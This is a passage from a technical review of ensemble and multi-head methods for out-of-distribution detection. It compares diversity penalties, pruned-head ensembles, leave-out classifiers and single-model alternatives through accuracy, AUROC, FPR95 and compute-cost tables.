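| Three backbones, one head each | 27.57% | 94.05% | 36.33% | 91.27% |
| Three backbones, five plain heads each | 22.32% | 95.10% | 34.33% | 91.30% |
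| Three backbones, five agree-disagree heads each | 14.75% | 97.12% | 32.03% | 92.10% |
| Five complete networks | 23.71% | 94.84% | 33.62% | 91.84% |
| One backbone, Mahalanobis distance | 22.97% | 95.09% | 65.47% | 83.43% |

On Spikformer, five heads on one backbone cut FPR95 by 20 points, matching five complete networks. In-distribution accuracy was 97.56% with five heads, 97.58% with one head and 98.44% with the five networks. On ResNet19-SNN, the heads cut FPR95 by only 5 points, leaving it well above that of the five networks.

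Anumasa and colleagues report no results for five plain heads on one backbone, so the 20-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of the new loss. The rows with three backbones allow a fairer comparison. On Spikformer, adding plain heads lowered FPR95 by 5.3 points, and the agree-disagree loss lowered it by another 7.6. On ResNet19-SNN, the reductions were 2.0 and 2.3 points. The plain heads may have helped because they have a hidden layer, which the original classifier lacks, and were trained for 100 more epochs.

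It is also unclear whether the gain requires several heads. Maximum softmax probability uses only the averaged prediction, and heads that choose different classes for a blurred image make that average less confident. Training one head to be unsure about blurred images might have a similar effect, but Anumasa and colleagues don't test this. On Spikformer, the Mahalanobis distance did about as well with one backbone and no new heads, although it failed badly on ResNet19-SNN.

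With MI as the score, the new loss lowered Spikformer's FPR95 on UCM from 33.80% to 25.83%, again with three backbones. But for ResNet19-SNN on satellite images that resemble the training classes, it raised FPR95 from 35.96% to 39.48%, though AUROC improved slightly.

### Penalizing correlated activations

Gillis and Spadon's main proposal also acts on what the heads compute instead of on their weights. Each head first turns the features into a short vector of D activations, and a linear layer turns those into logits. For a batch of N inputs, let Z be the matrix with N rows that holds the activations of all K heads side by side, after subtracting each column's mean. The penalty is

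Ω_cov = (1/KD) ‖(1/N) ZᵀZ − I‖²,

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of all squared entries. The matrix (1/N) ZᵀZ contains the variances of the activations on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The penalty therefore pushes every variance toward one and every covariance toward zero. For two heads with one activation each, both with variance one and with correlation r, it equals r². Reducing the correlation from 0.9 to 0.2 would lower the penalty from 0.81 to 0.04.

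Swapping features in one head's lower layer no longer satisfies the penalty, because the second head's activations would still be perfectly correlated with the first head's. Gillis and Spadon tested this with 32 two-layer heads that were trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then given 5 to 9. They measured how different the heads' activations were on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores changes the next layer can undo.

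| Penalty | Difference between activations | AUROC on digits 5 to 9 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 88.8% | 99.8% |
| On weights | 0.015 | 88.7% | 99.8% |
| On activations | 0.520 | 94.4% | 99.8% |

The weight penalty had no effect here. It helped when the heads had only one layer, because no layer above them could undo it, and Gillis and Spadon compare against this stronger version on other backbones. The next table gives AUROC with MI as the score. The percentage after each backbone is its ID accuracy.

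| Frozen backbone | Near-OOD, weights | Near-OOD, activations | Far-OOD, weights | Far-OOD, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 (95.0%) | 87.8% | 88.1% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-18 (94.0%) | 84.3% | 85.8% | 89.2% | 91.2% |
| DistilBERT (87.2%) | 77.3% | 75.2% | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| Small convolutional network (81.0%) | 64.4% | 59.1% | 67.9% | 60.5% |

On the two strong image backbones, the activation penalty raised far-OOD AUROC by about 2 points without lowering accuracy. An ablation on ResNet-18 suggests that the gain doesn't come from the extra layer, since two-layer heads with no penalty reached only 72.5% on near-OOD and 75.8% on far-OOD inputs.

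On the small network, the activation penalty made the variance of the heads' predictions on ID inputs about 170 times as high as the weight penalty did, but AUROC fell by 5 points on near-OOD inputs and 7 on far-OOD inputs. Even an ensemble of ten complete networks scored by MI had a far-OOD AUROC of only 67.2%, compared with 72.3% for one network scored by maximum softmax probability.

Gillis and Spadon froze DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, averaged its final hidden states over each text to get 768 features, and trained 32 heads to sort newsgroup posts into five topics. They used posts from five related topics as near-OOD data and posts with their words shuffled as far-OOD data. The weight penalty raised far-OOD AUROC from 82.5% for plain heads to 88.1% and accuracy from 87.2% to 87.9%. Replacing it with the activation penalty lowered near-OOD AUROC by 2 points and made no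 clear difference on shuffled posts. They report no FPR95 for this test, and few real inputs look like shuffled posts, so the test is weak evidence about how a deployed language model would behave.

Gillis and Spadon conclude that greater diversity improves detection only when the backbone's features are good. The table is consistent with this, but accuracy is a poor measure of whether features are good enough. The activation penalty also had the higher far-OOD AUROC on a CIFAR-100 network with 74.0% accuracy and on a deliberately hardened WideResNet with 87.4%, which is about the same accuracy as DistilBERT. Without a separate measure of feature quality, the penalty has to be tested on each network to find out whether it helps.

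On ResNet-18, detection was best with a penalty weight of about 0.5. At a weight of 4, near-OOD AUROC fell to 76.5% and far-OOD AUROC to 83.3%, even though the heads' activations kept becoming more different. There may be too few useful features for all the heads. In the digit experiment, 32 heads with 32 activations each have 1,024 activations but only 128 features to compute them from. If the activations are linear functions of the features, they can't all be uncorrelated, and the penalty can't fall below 1 − 128/1,024, or 0.875. Pushing the penalty toward that limit may leave some heads with features that barely help predict the class, and those heads will disagree with the others on familiar inputs as well.

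### Simpler scores on the same backbone

Gillis and Spadon also compared their ResNet-18 heads with scores from the original single network. OOD is the positive class in this table.

| Detector | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 plain heads, MI | 90.0% | 81.2% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| 32 heads, weight penalty, MI | 76.9% | 84.3% | 34.3% | 89.2% |
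| 32 heads, activation penalty, MI | 66.3% | 85.8% | 28.8% | 91.2% |
| One head, maximum softmax probability | 53.1% | 85.9% | 28.2% | 90.9% |
| No heads, nearest-neighbour distance | 43.0% | 88.7% | 21.8% | 93.4% |

Each penalty improved on plain heads, and the activation penalty helped most. But near-OOD FPR95 for the best heads scored by MI was 23 points higher than for nearest-neighbour distance on the same frozen features, and 13 points higher than for maximum softmax probability, which needs only the original head. Plain heads had the same FPR95 for both groups, which suggests that the threshold fell on the same tied score each time.

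The comparison puts the heads at somewhat of a disadvantage because it scores them only by measures that depend on their disagreement. In earlier tests on complete networks, mutual information (MI) was often a worse score than entropy or energy. The averaged prediction of the same 32 heads might do better than their MI, but Gillis and Spadon don't report it.

### Making members agree by construction

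Instead of training heads to disagree, Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, starts with one trained network and makes copies that are forced to agree on familiar inputs:

1. Add random changes to the weights of one hidden layer.
2. Run a set of training images through the changed layer.
3. Refit the next layer by least squares, so that its outputs on those images match the original network's as closely as possible.
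4. Repeat with new random changes for each member, then average the members' probabilities and use their entropy as the score.

The refitted layer cancels the random changes for inputs that resemble the training images. For other inputs the correction may fail, and the members then disagree. The method needs no labels, blurred images or penalty weight for diversity, but it does require choosing the size of the random changes, which Quint did using ID data alone.

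On CIFAR-10, this method had a near-OOD FPR95 of 33.1% and an AUROC of 91.6%, compared with 40.4% and 91.1% for five complete networks. Its accuracy was lower, at 95.6% against 96.6%. An epinet, a small network that adds many possible predictions to a shared backbone, had an FPR95 of 63.4%. The members in this method take more compute to run than ordinary heads, because each one needs its own pass through every layer from the changed one onward.

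Changing only the last block of a large ImageNet network makes the method more like a last-layer ensemble. Twenty such members had an AUROC of 76.5% on near-OOD inputs and 87.9% on far-OOD inputs. Without the least-squares correction, which forces the members to agree on familiar inputs, the figures fell to 72.5% and 84.4%. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from the original network's features, did better than the members' disagreement, with 78.8% and 92.6%. A distance in feature space also did better on ResNet-18.

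### How many heads to use

Adding heads can make a disagreement score worse. Gillis and colleagues also ran their house-number experiment with 10 and 100 heads, and FPR95 rose with the number of heads for all four scores. For their own score, which combines confidence with disagreement, it rose from 17.3% with 5 heads to 23.8% with 10. The AUROC of the average divergence between pairs of heads fell to 89.1% with 100 heads.

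Accuracy stayed at about 95%, so it did not reveal the problem. The heads also became more diverse, and the variance of their predictions on ID inputs more than tripled between 5 and 100 heads. Counting more heads could raise the measured variance by at most a quarter, so it cannot explain an increase this large. The extra disagreement on ID inputs was the problem. Gillis and colleagues found that, for the pairwise score, it moved ID inputs into a range that some OOD inputs also occupied.

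They tried to control this with a layer that reduces the probability of classes on which the heads disagree. It multiplies each head's probability for class c by

Γ_c = 1 − exp(−p̄_c / (k_c s_c)),

where p̄_c is the average probability of the class, s_c is its standard deviation across heads, and k_c is a sensitivity that the network learns. The layer then rescales each head's probabilities to add up to one. With k_c = 1, a class with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 10% keeps 99.8% of its probability before rescaling. A class with an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 30% keeps only 63%. The layer lowered FPR95 from 17.3% to 16.7% with 5 heads and from 23.8% to 22.7% with 10, but both changes are within the variation between training runs. With 100 heads it didn't help.

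Adding heads doesn't always hurt detection. When Gillis and colleagues used dropout to make the members differ, their score had an FPR95 of about 21.6% regardless of the number of heads. In Gillis and Spadon's digit experiment, going from 4 to 128 plain heads changed near-OOD AUROC by only 0.1 points. Anumasa and colleagues tested two to seven heads on a single ResNet19-SNN backbone. With λ = 0.3, FPR95 was 40.5% with two heads, 38.0% with five and 39.2% with seven, with standard deviations of about 5 points. With five heads, changing λ between 0.1 and 0.5 moved FPR95 by only 1.1 points.

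Extra heads add so little because averaging highly correlated scores barely reduces their variance. If the heads' scores have a correlation of 0.95, averaging five of them leaves 96% of a single head's variance, and averaging infinitely many leaves 95%. Two heads may be too few for a disagreement score, because their mutual information can't exceed 0.69 nats. Five is a reasonable starting point, and using more needs support from validation data.

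### Checking whether the heads have collapsed

The following routine needs held-out ID inputs and validation OOD inputs from several sources. The OOD inputs shouldn't be the kind used to train the heads to disagree. For example, validating on blurred images would make the agree-disagree loss look better than it is, because the heads were trained to disagree on such images.

1. Train one head and five plain heads on the same frozen backbone, giving the single head the same layers and training time as the others. Save every head's logits on both sets of inputs.
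2. Compute MI for each input, and compare its distribution on ID inputs with its distribution on OOD inputs. Count how many inputs have an MI of exactly zero, since ties can ruin FPR95.
3. Measure the accuracy of each head separately as well as the accuracy of the average. If four heads are good and one is guessing, the average may still be accurate, but the bad head will disagree with the others on everything.
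4. Add a diversity penalty and try several strengths, including zero, with the number of heads fixed. Then vary the number of heads at the best strength. Repeat with several backbone seeds, because differences of a few points are common between seeds.
5. Choose the setting by validation FPR95 and AUROC, using the averaged prediction as well as MI. Don't choose it by diversity.

The MI values from step 2 usually suggest what to change:

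| MI on ID inputs | MI on OOD inputs | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The heads have collapsed, or the backbone gives both kinds of input the same features | A diversity penalty; if that fails, a second backbone |
| Low | High | The heads disagree where they should | Keep the setting and check FPR95 |
| High | High | The penalty is too strong, there are too many heads, or one head is inaccurate | A weaker penalty, fewer heads, or retraining the bad head |
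| High | Low | The heads disagree about ambiguous ID inputs but share confident errors on OOD inputs | A score based on features, or a different backbone |

A second backbone can help even when no penalty helps, because it supplies new features. On Spikformer, using two backbones instead of one, each with five agree-disagree heads, lowered FPR95 on UCM from 23.41% to 16.87%. In the ResNet19-SNN tests, a second backbone lowered FPR95 from 39.19% to 34.33%, while changing the number of heads or the strength of the penalty had no comparable effect.

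## Checking accuracy on familiar inputs and the cost of the ensemble

A network used for OOD detection still has to label familiar inputs, and ensembling can change its accuracy on them. Averaging the predictions of complete, fully trained networks usually raises ID accuracy. Suppose three members each label 80% of inputs correctly and make independent errors. A majority vote is then right 89.6% of the time, because two members rarely err on the same input.

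Real networks share many of their errors, so the gain is smaller. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) trained 30 networks on CIFAR-100 and drew ensembles of different sizes from them. Accuracy rose from 73.6% for one network to 76.1% for two, 78.2% for five and 79.2% for twenty.

Accuracy can fall when the ensemble's members are weaker than the network they replace. They may be smaller, pruned, or trained on fewer classes or less data. Accuracy can also fall when a diversity term in the loss outweighs the classification loss.

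Small differences in accuracy need a paired comparison on the same test inputs. Suppose that, of 10,000 ID images, 165 are labeled correctly only by the ensemble and 135 only by the single network. The ensemble's accuracy is then 0.3 points higher, with a standard error of √300 / 10,000, or about 0.17 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

The detector's threshold also affects accuracy on the inputs it accepts. Suppose a classifier labels 92% of ID inputs correctly, and its detector flags 5% of all ID inputs. If 60% of the flagged inputs had correct labels, then out of 100 ID inputs the detector accepts 95, and 89 of those have correct labels, for an accuracy of 93.7%. This figure is worth reporting next to ID accuracy because it covers only the labels that users receive.

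### Smaller members on a fixed budget

In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads for Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) compared several three-member ensembles, including their own method, Hydra Ensembles. All were based on the image Transformer ViT-B/16. For the deep ensemble, they pre-trained three networks separately on the 13 million images of ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned them.

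| Detector | ImageNet-1K accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 80.67% | 84.40% | 50.25% | 92.15% | 85.46% | 40.27% |
| Deep ensemble | 82.19% | 85.48% | 46.93% | 93.52% | 86.08% | 38.67% |
| Packed-Ensembles | 79.23% | 83.26% | 51.65% | 90.63% | 86.99% | 38.54% |
| MIMO | 80.59% | 83.63% | 52.64% | 92.62% | 88.08% | 37.00% |
| One pruned network, heads chosen with OOD data | 80.22% | 85.71% | 50.23% | 91.67% | 89.77% | 37.79% |
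| Hydra Ensembles, heads chosen without OOD data | 81.20% | 85.36% | 50.50% | 92.00% | 88.89% | 39.57% |
| Hydra Ensembles, heads chosen with OOD data | 80.88% | 86.29% | 47.62% | 92.11% | 89.43% | 36.44% |

The deep ensemble improved all three measures on both datasets and had the highest accuracy. The comparison does not include the variation between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

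Packed-Ensembles divides one network into separate, narrower networks that run side by side. With the settings used here, each of the three members has about two-thirds of the original width and about four-ninths of the weights. On ImageNet-1K, the packed ensemble had a higher FPR95, lower AUROC and lower accuracy than one full-size network. On CIFAR-100, it lowered FPR95 by 1.7 points and raised AUROC by 1.5, but accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

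MIMO trains one network to take several images at once and predict a label for each. At test time, it receives several copies of the same image and averages the predictions. Its members share the network's capacity, and the effect on accuracy depends heavily on the network. MIMO gained half a point on CIFAR-100 in the table above, but it lost 21 points in *Split-Ensemble* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). In that experiment, a single ResNet-18 reached 75.9%, four complete networks reached 80.1% and MIMO reached 54.9%. Chen, Yang and colleagues ran MIMO with its default settings, so poor tuning may explain part of the loss. Gabetni and colleagues also used a much larger, pre-trained network.

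### Pruning and merging attention heads

Hydra Ensembles saves weights by removing attention heads, the parts of a Transformer layer that compute how much information each patch of an image takes from the other patches. ViT-B/16 has twelve attention heads in each layer. The method works as follows:

1. Make three copies of one trained network.
2. Score the attention heads in each copy and remove the least important ones. The copies lose different heads and keep an average of eight per layer for ImageNet-1K or ten for CIFAR-100.
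3. Fine-tune each copy separately on the training set.
4. Put the copies' remaining attention heads side by side in one network, so that each copy's features pass only through its own heads.
5. Average the copies' weights in the other main part of each layer, a small feed-forward network, so that all three copies share it.

Averaging weights can work here because all three copies come from the same trained network, so their units still line up.

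Gabetni and colleagues score heads in two ways. The first multiplies each weight by its gradient and averages the absolute values to estimate how much the loss depends on the head, using only ordinary training data. The second measures how much each head contributes to accuracy and to OOD detection, using OOD validation images from OpenImage-O and Tiny ImageNet. They excluded both datasets from the test.

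This choice of heads, rather than the ensemble, accounts for much of the improvement in AUROC. On ImageNet-1K, pruning one network with OOD data raised AUROC by 1.3 points, and combining three pruned copies added another 0.6. On CIFAR-100, the single pruned network had a higher AUROC than the ensemble. The ensemble improved FPR95 more, lowering it by 2.6 points on ImageNet-1K, where pruning alone had not changed it.

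The deep ensemble used no OOD images, so it is fairer to compare it with the version of Hydra Ensembles that also used none. On ImageNet-1K, the deep ensemble had better accuracy, AUROC and FPR95, with FPR95 3.6 points lower. On CIFAR-100, it had better accuracy and FPR95 but a worse AUROC.

Pruning four heads per layer by the gradient score cut ImageNet-1K accuracy from 80.67% to 66.46% and near-OOD AUROC from 77.96% to 68.14%. Fine-tuning brought accuracy back to 80.68%. Without fine-tuning, the heads chosen for accuracy gave 73.41% accuracy and an AUROC of 80.80%, while the heads chosen for detection gave a lower accuracy of 71.11% but a higher AUROC of 81.89%.

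Combining the copies can recover some accuracy even without fine-tuning. Gabetni and colleagues also pruned OpenCLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. Average accuracy over nine datasets fell from 73.65% to 71.91% with one pruned model but rose to 74.00% with three combined. Nearly all of the improvement in detection came from pruning, since FPR95 with ImageNet-1K as the ID data fell from 75.20% to 68.26% with one pruned model and to 68.05% with three.

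Each copy needs to have a different set of heads removed. In a separate ImageNet-1K test, three copies with the same heads removed reached 80.12% accuracy, compared with 80.11% for one copy. When a different random selection from the same list of candidates was removed from each copy, accuracy rose to 80.80% and FPR95 was 2.7 points lower.

### Treating some training classes as outliers

An older group of methods trains each member to make uncertain predictions on classes that the other members learn. These held-back classes stand in for OOD data, so training needs no outside images, but each member may learn less about the classification task.

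Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, divide the N classes into K groups and train K networks. Each network treats one group as outliers and learns to classify the rest. Its loss is

L = L_CE + β max(m + H_ID − H_out, 0),

where L_CE is the cross-entropy on the classes it learns, H_ID is its average entropy on those classes, H_out is its average entropy on the held-back group, and m is a margin of 0.4. The second term pushes H_out up until it exceeds H_ID by the margin, then has no further effect.

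To classify an image, the detector gives each network's held-back classes a probability of zero and averages the networks' outputs. Suppose there are five networks and 100 classes, and the image belongs to a class that the fifth network held back. If the other four networks each give the correct class 60%, that class averages 48%. The fifth network ideally spreads its probability evenly over 80 wrong classes, which adds only 0.25 percentage points to each class's average, so the correct class still has the highest average. If the fifth network is confident in one wrong class, it can add as much as 20 percentage points to that class's average.

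The table shows how accuracy on CIFAR-100 changed with the number of groups. The FPR95 figures are for scene images from iSUN and are probably optimistic, because Vyas and colleagues also used iSUN to tune the method.

| Groups and networks | ID accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76.41% | 32.37% |
| 5 | 80.01% | 22.95% |
| 10 | 81.94% | 28.71% |
| 20 | 82.33% | 23.85% |

With more groups, each network holds back fewer classes, but the ensemble also has more networks, so the table doesn't separate the two effects.

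With five networks, removing the margin and rewarding higher entropy without a limit lowered accuracy from 80.01% to 72.99% and AUROC from 95.69% to 88.26%. A network with 80 classes can reach an entropy of up to 4.38 nats on the held-back group, so without the margin, raising entropy keeps reducing the loss long after the two kinds of input are distinguishable. Giving all the held-back classes a single extra "outlier" label lowered accuracy further, to 54.18%.

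The five leave-out networks were more accurate than one ordinary DenseNet on CIFAR-100 (80.1% against 77.7%) but less accurate on CIFAR-10 (95.0% against 95.5%). Vyas and colleagues don't compare them with five ordinary networks. In the experiment by Jordahn and colleagues, five ordinary networks gained 4.6 points on CIFAR-100, although with a different architecture. Leaving classes out may therefore make an ensemble less accurate than five ordinary networks, even when it beats a single network.

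In text classification, *kFolden* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) does compare its method with an ordinary ensemble of equal size. For a task with k classes, the method trains k networks, each with one class held back. A penalty pushes each network to assign equal probability to all the other classes when it is given examples from its held-back class. Li and colleagues used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, to sort news articles into four topics, and used articles on four other topics, such as health and entertainment, as OOD data.

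| Detector | ID accuracy | AUROC | OOD articles detected when 95% of ID articles are accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 85.62% | 82.53% | 60.36% |
| Four ordinary networks | 88.16% | 82.85% | 61.95% |
| Four leave-out networks | 88.92% | 83.61% | 63.42% |

The gains over four ordinary networks are small, and the paper reports no spread over seeds. Some figures for another dataset, newsgroup posts, can't be right. A detector that catches 62.40% of OOD inputs while accepting 95% of ID inputs must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 62.40%, or 59.3%, but one entry lists an AUROC of 58.29% with that detection rate.

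In Split-Ensemble, each member learns only a small group of similar classes, with one extra output for everything else, and the detector joins the members' class outputs into one list. With 100 classes and 25 in a member's group, the training target for an image outside that group is 1% for each of the 25 classes and 75% for the extra output. Training a two-member version with 100% on the extra output instead lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 71.0%. Split-Ensemble shares early layers among the members, separates them where their tasks need different weights, and removes filters until the whole ensemble needs about as much computation as one ordinary network.

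Chen and colleagues report that Split-Ensemble raised average AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 8.1 points over a single network. All of the improvement comes from the two datasets of random noise in that average. The table below averages the results for the other six datasets, which contain photographs.

| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
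| One network | 94.7% | 90.4% | 44.7% | 75.9% | 83.4% | 68.1% |
| Four complete networks | 95.7% | 92.4% | 35.9% | 80.1% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| Split-Ensemble | 95.5% | 93.5% | 39.1% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 70.1% |

On CIFAR-10, Split-Ensemble improved both accuracy and detection while using about as much computation as one network. On CIFAR-100, it improved accuracy by 1.8 points but didn't improve the detection of photographs.

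### Losses that accuracy doesn't show

In-distribution performance can also get worse while accuracy stays the same. Jordahn and colleagues compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution. They measured the average log probability that each ensemble gives to the correct label, where higher is better.

One Bayesian method approximates the distribution of the last layer's weights and then refines its shape. For single networks on CIFAR-100, it improved the average log probability of the correct label from −1.022 to −0.995. For ensembles of twenty networks, it was worse than the ordinary ensemble, at −0.805 compared with −0.755. These two ensemble scores correspond to typical probabilities of 44.7% and 47.0% for the correct label. The two ensembles hardly differed in accuracy, at 79.1% and 79.2%.

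Across Jordahn and colleagues' classification datasets, Bayesian members still gave large ensembles a slightly higher AUROC. They suggest that averaging members that are already well calibrated can make the ensemble underconfident. Only users who act on the probabilities, rather than just the labels, would notice. The underconfidence would show up in the average log probability or in the calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy.

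### Whether better accuracy means better detection

An ensemble's accuracy can be measured without OOD data, but it is not a safe guide to how well the ensemble detects OOD inputs. Gabetni and colleagues tested the same twelve detectors, including five not in the table above, on ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC across the twelve is 0.72 on ImageNet-1K but −0.21 on CIFAR-100. With only twelve detectors, the second figure is consistent with no relationship.

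The four complete networks trained by Chen and colleagues are a more extreme case. On CIFAR-100, they raised accuracy by 4.2 points but increased FPR95 on photographs by nearly 11 points. That is unusual for a deep ensemble, and other baselines in the same work look weak. For example, four networks gained only 0.4 points of accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

Across the 56 ImageNet networks in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, OOD detection improved with accuracy up to about the level of standard training, then tended to get worse as more elaborate training recipes raised accuracy further. The best recipe also depended on which detection score was used. An accuracy check can therefore rule out an ensemble that classifies badly, but it can't replace a test on OOD inputs.

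### Training, storage, computation and latency

An ensemble has four separate costs, and a method that reduces one may leave the others unchanged.

An ensemble's training compute includes every run needed to produce its members. Pre-training one ViT-B/16 for 90 epochs on ImageNet-21K means processing about 1.2 billion images. A deep ensemble of three requires about 3.6 billion, while Hydra Ensembles requires one such pre-training run and three much shorter rounds of fine-tuning. The total should also include candidates left out of the final ensemble and any runs used for tuning.

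Storage covers the weights and anything else the score requires. BatchEnsemble needs little more storage than one network. A nearest-neighbour score can need more storage than the network. For CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images with 512 features each require 25.6 million stored numbers, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. An ensemble of five networks, each with its own stored features, multiplies both figures by five.

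Sharing weights doesn't necessarily reduce computation, the number of arithmetic operations per input. A BatchEnsemble with four members still needs about four times the computation of one network, because each member has to process the input. Bayesian ensembles can need far more. When Jordahn and colleagues drew 200 samples from distributions over all the weights, each prediction required 200 complete passes through the network, compared with 20 for an ordinary ensemble of 20 members.

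Latency is the time a user waits for an answer. It depends on the hardware and on how many operations can run at once. The table shows measurements by Gabetni and colleagues for ImageNet-1K, using 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and a reported batch size of four.

| Model | Weights | Multiply-adds | Time per batch, 16-bit | Time per batch, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 86.6 million | 17.6 billion | 6.15 ms | 8.34 ms |
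| Deep ensemble of three | 259.7 million | 52.7 billion | 18.42 ms | 25.16 ms |
| Hydra Ensembles | 116.3 million | 46.2 billion | 6.55 ms | 21.97 ms |

Hydra Ensembles has only a third more weights than one network but needs 2.6 times the computation. With d features, a standard layer has 4d² attention weights and 8d² feed-forward weights. Three copies that each keep eight of twelve attention heads have 3 × (8/12) × 4d² = 8d² attention weights, plus one shared feed-forward part of 8d². The total is 16d², compared with 12d² for one network. But all three copies' features pass through the shared part, so the work for each patch is proportional to 8d² + 3 × 8d² = 32d² rather than 16d².

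With 16-bit numbers, the extra computation increased latency by only 7%, which Gabetni and colleagues attribute to specialized GPU hardware and a faster attention algorithm. With 32-bit numbers, most of the advantage disappeared. The deep ensemble took three times as long as one network in both formats, which suggests that its members ran one after another. Running them at the same time would be a fairer test of latency, and larger batches might shrink the gap by leaving less of the GPU idle.

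Running the networks in parallel shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation. If one network takes 20 ms, five take 100 ms in sequence on one device. On five devices they take little more than 20 ms, but they still use 100 ms of device time and roughly the same energy. A busy service can therefore handle fewer inputs on the same hardware than with a single network.

### Five networks or three backbones with five heads each

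The spiking networks of Anumasa and colleagues, whose heads are tiny compared with their backbones, make a useful worked example.

| | Five complete networks | Three backbones with five heads each |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone parameters | 5 × 12.5 = 62.5 million | 3 × 12.5 = 37.5 million |
| Head parameters | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 million | 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 million |
| Total | 63 million | 39 million |
| Backbone passes per input | 5 | 3 |
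| Predictions per input | 5 | 15 |

The shared design needs 38% less storage than the five networks and, if the heads' computation is negligible, about 40% less computation. Counting predictions instead of backbone passes would wrongly suggest that it needs three times as much computation as the five networks.

The saving in training is less certain. The heads train for 100 further epochs on a frozen backbone, and the images still have to pass through it. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so each of these epochs takes about a third as much as a full one. If each backbone trains for T epochs, the shared design takes about as much compute as 3T + 3 × 100/3 = 3T + 100 full epochs, compared with 5T for five networks, so it saves compute only if T is more than 50. Storing the backbone's features would avoid the repeated passes, but this is harder with the agree-disagree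 method because it blurs a new random selection of images each time.

### Distilling the ensemble into one network

Distillation trains a single student network to reproduce an ensemble's averaged probabilities. The student needs about as much storage and inference compute as one ordinary network of the same size, but distillation still requires training the whole ensemble first.

The average also discards the members' disagreement. Two members that confidently predict different classes can give the student the same target as two uncertain members. An ordinary student therefore can't produce a mutual information score, though its entropy or energy may still work as scores. The student would need extra outputs to learn how much the members differ.

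A student network distilled from the ensemble on ID data alone is trained to match it on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy could equal the ensemble's while its FPR95 stays close to that of a single network. The student therefore needs its own threshold and its own tests of accuracy, AUROC and FPR95.

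## Testing the ensemble against a single model

Five networks may detect unfamiliar inputs better than one and still be a poor use of compute, because one larger network, or the original network with a better method of scoring inputs, might do as well. To rule this out, a test has to compare the ensemble with both of these alternatives.

| Rival | What a win for the ensemble shows | What it leaves open |
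|---|---|---|
| The average member | Combining the members beats picking one at random | Whether one member is as good as the ensemble |
| The best member, chosen on validation data | Combining the members beats selecting one | Whether the gain justifies the extra computation |
| A larger model of equal size or computation | Several models use that budget better than one | Whether the larger model had equally good training |
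| The same single model with a better score | A better formula on one model can't replace the ensemble | Whether the ensemble would also gain from that score |
| One model with several scores combined | Different models add information that different scores on one model don't | Whether the ensemble would gain from combined scores too |

Changing the out-of-distribution score can affect detection more than adding networks or heads. On ImageNet-200, a single network scored by energy beat an ensemble scored by entropy, and nearest-neighbour distance on one backbone beat 32 heads scored by their disagreement.

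A comparison between an ensemble and a single model should specify whether they have the same number of weights or use the same amount of computation, because one can change without the other. For example, raising the width and height of the input images from 160 to 224 pixels roughly doubles the computation of a convolutional network without adding any weights.

### The case that ensembles are unnecessary

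Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that one larger network can match the benefits usually credited to ensembles. They start with the claim that disagreement between members reveals shifted data. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction p as U(p) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ², which is zero when one class has all the probability. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction p̄ then splits exactly into two parts:

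U(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ U(pₘ) + V.

The first part is the members' average uncertainty. V is the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes, and measures their disagreement. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each has an uncertainty of 0.18, the average of their predictions has an uncertainty of 0.50, and V is 0.32.

If disagreement carried information of its own, V should be higher on shifted images even when the members are equally uncertain. Abe and colleagues tested this in three steps:

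1. They trained ensembles of five networks, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet.
2. They computed V and the members' average uncertainty for every familiar and shifted test image.
3. They compared V between familiar and shifted images that had the same average uncertainty.

Disagreement between members (V) was higher overall on the shifted images, but at any given level of average uncertainty it was almost the same for shifted and unshifted images. The members disagreed more on shifted data because each was less certain there, and a single network's own uncertainty can already reveal that.

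V, the members' disagreement on an image, also equals the amount by which averaging their predictions improves the Brier score. This score is the squared distance between a prediction and the correct answer, written as one for the right class and zero for the others. If the first class is correct in the example above, the two members score 0.02 and 1.62, for an average of 0.82, and their averaged prediction scores 0.50. The improvement is 0.32, which is V. Abe and colleagues asked whether a larger network improves the score on the same images.

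An ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single WideResNet-18-4 both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. Their per-image improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is automatic, because both have more room to improve on images that the single ResNet-18 gets badly wrong. But the improvements were about as similar as those of two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks. Because the comparison matches performance rather than size, it shows that one network can do as well as an ensemble, but not that it needs less compute.

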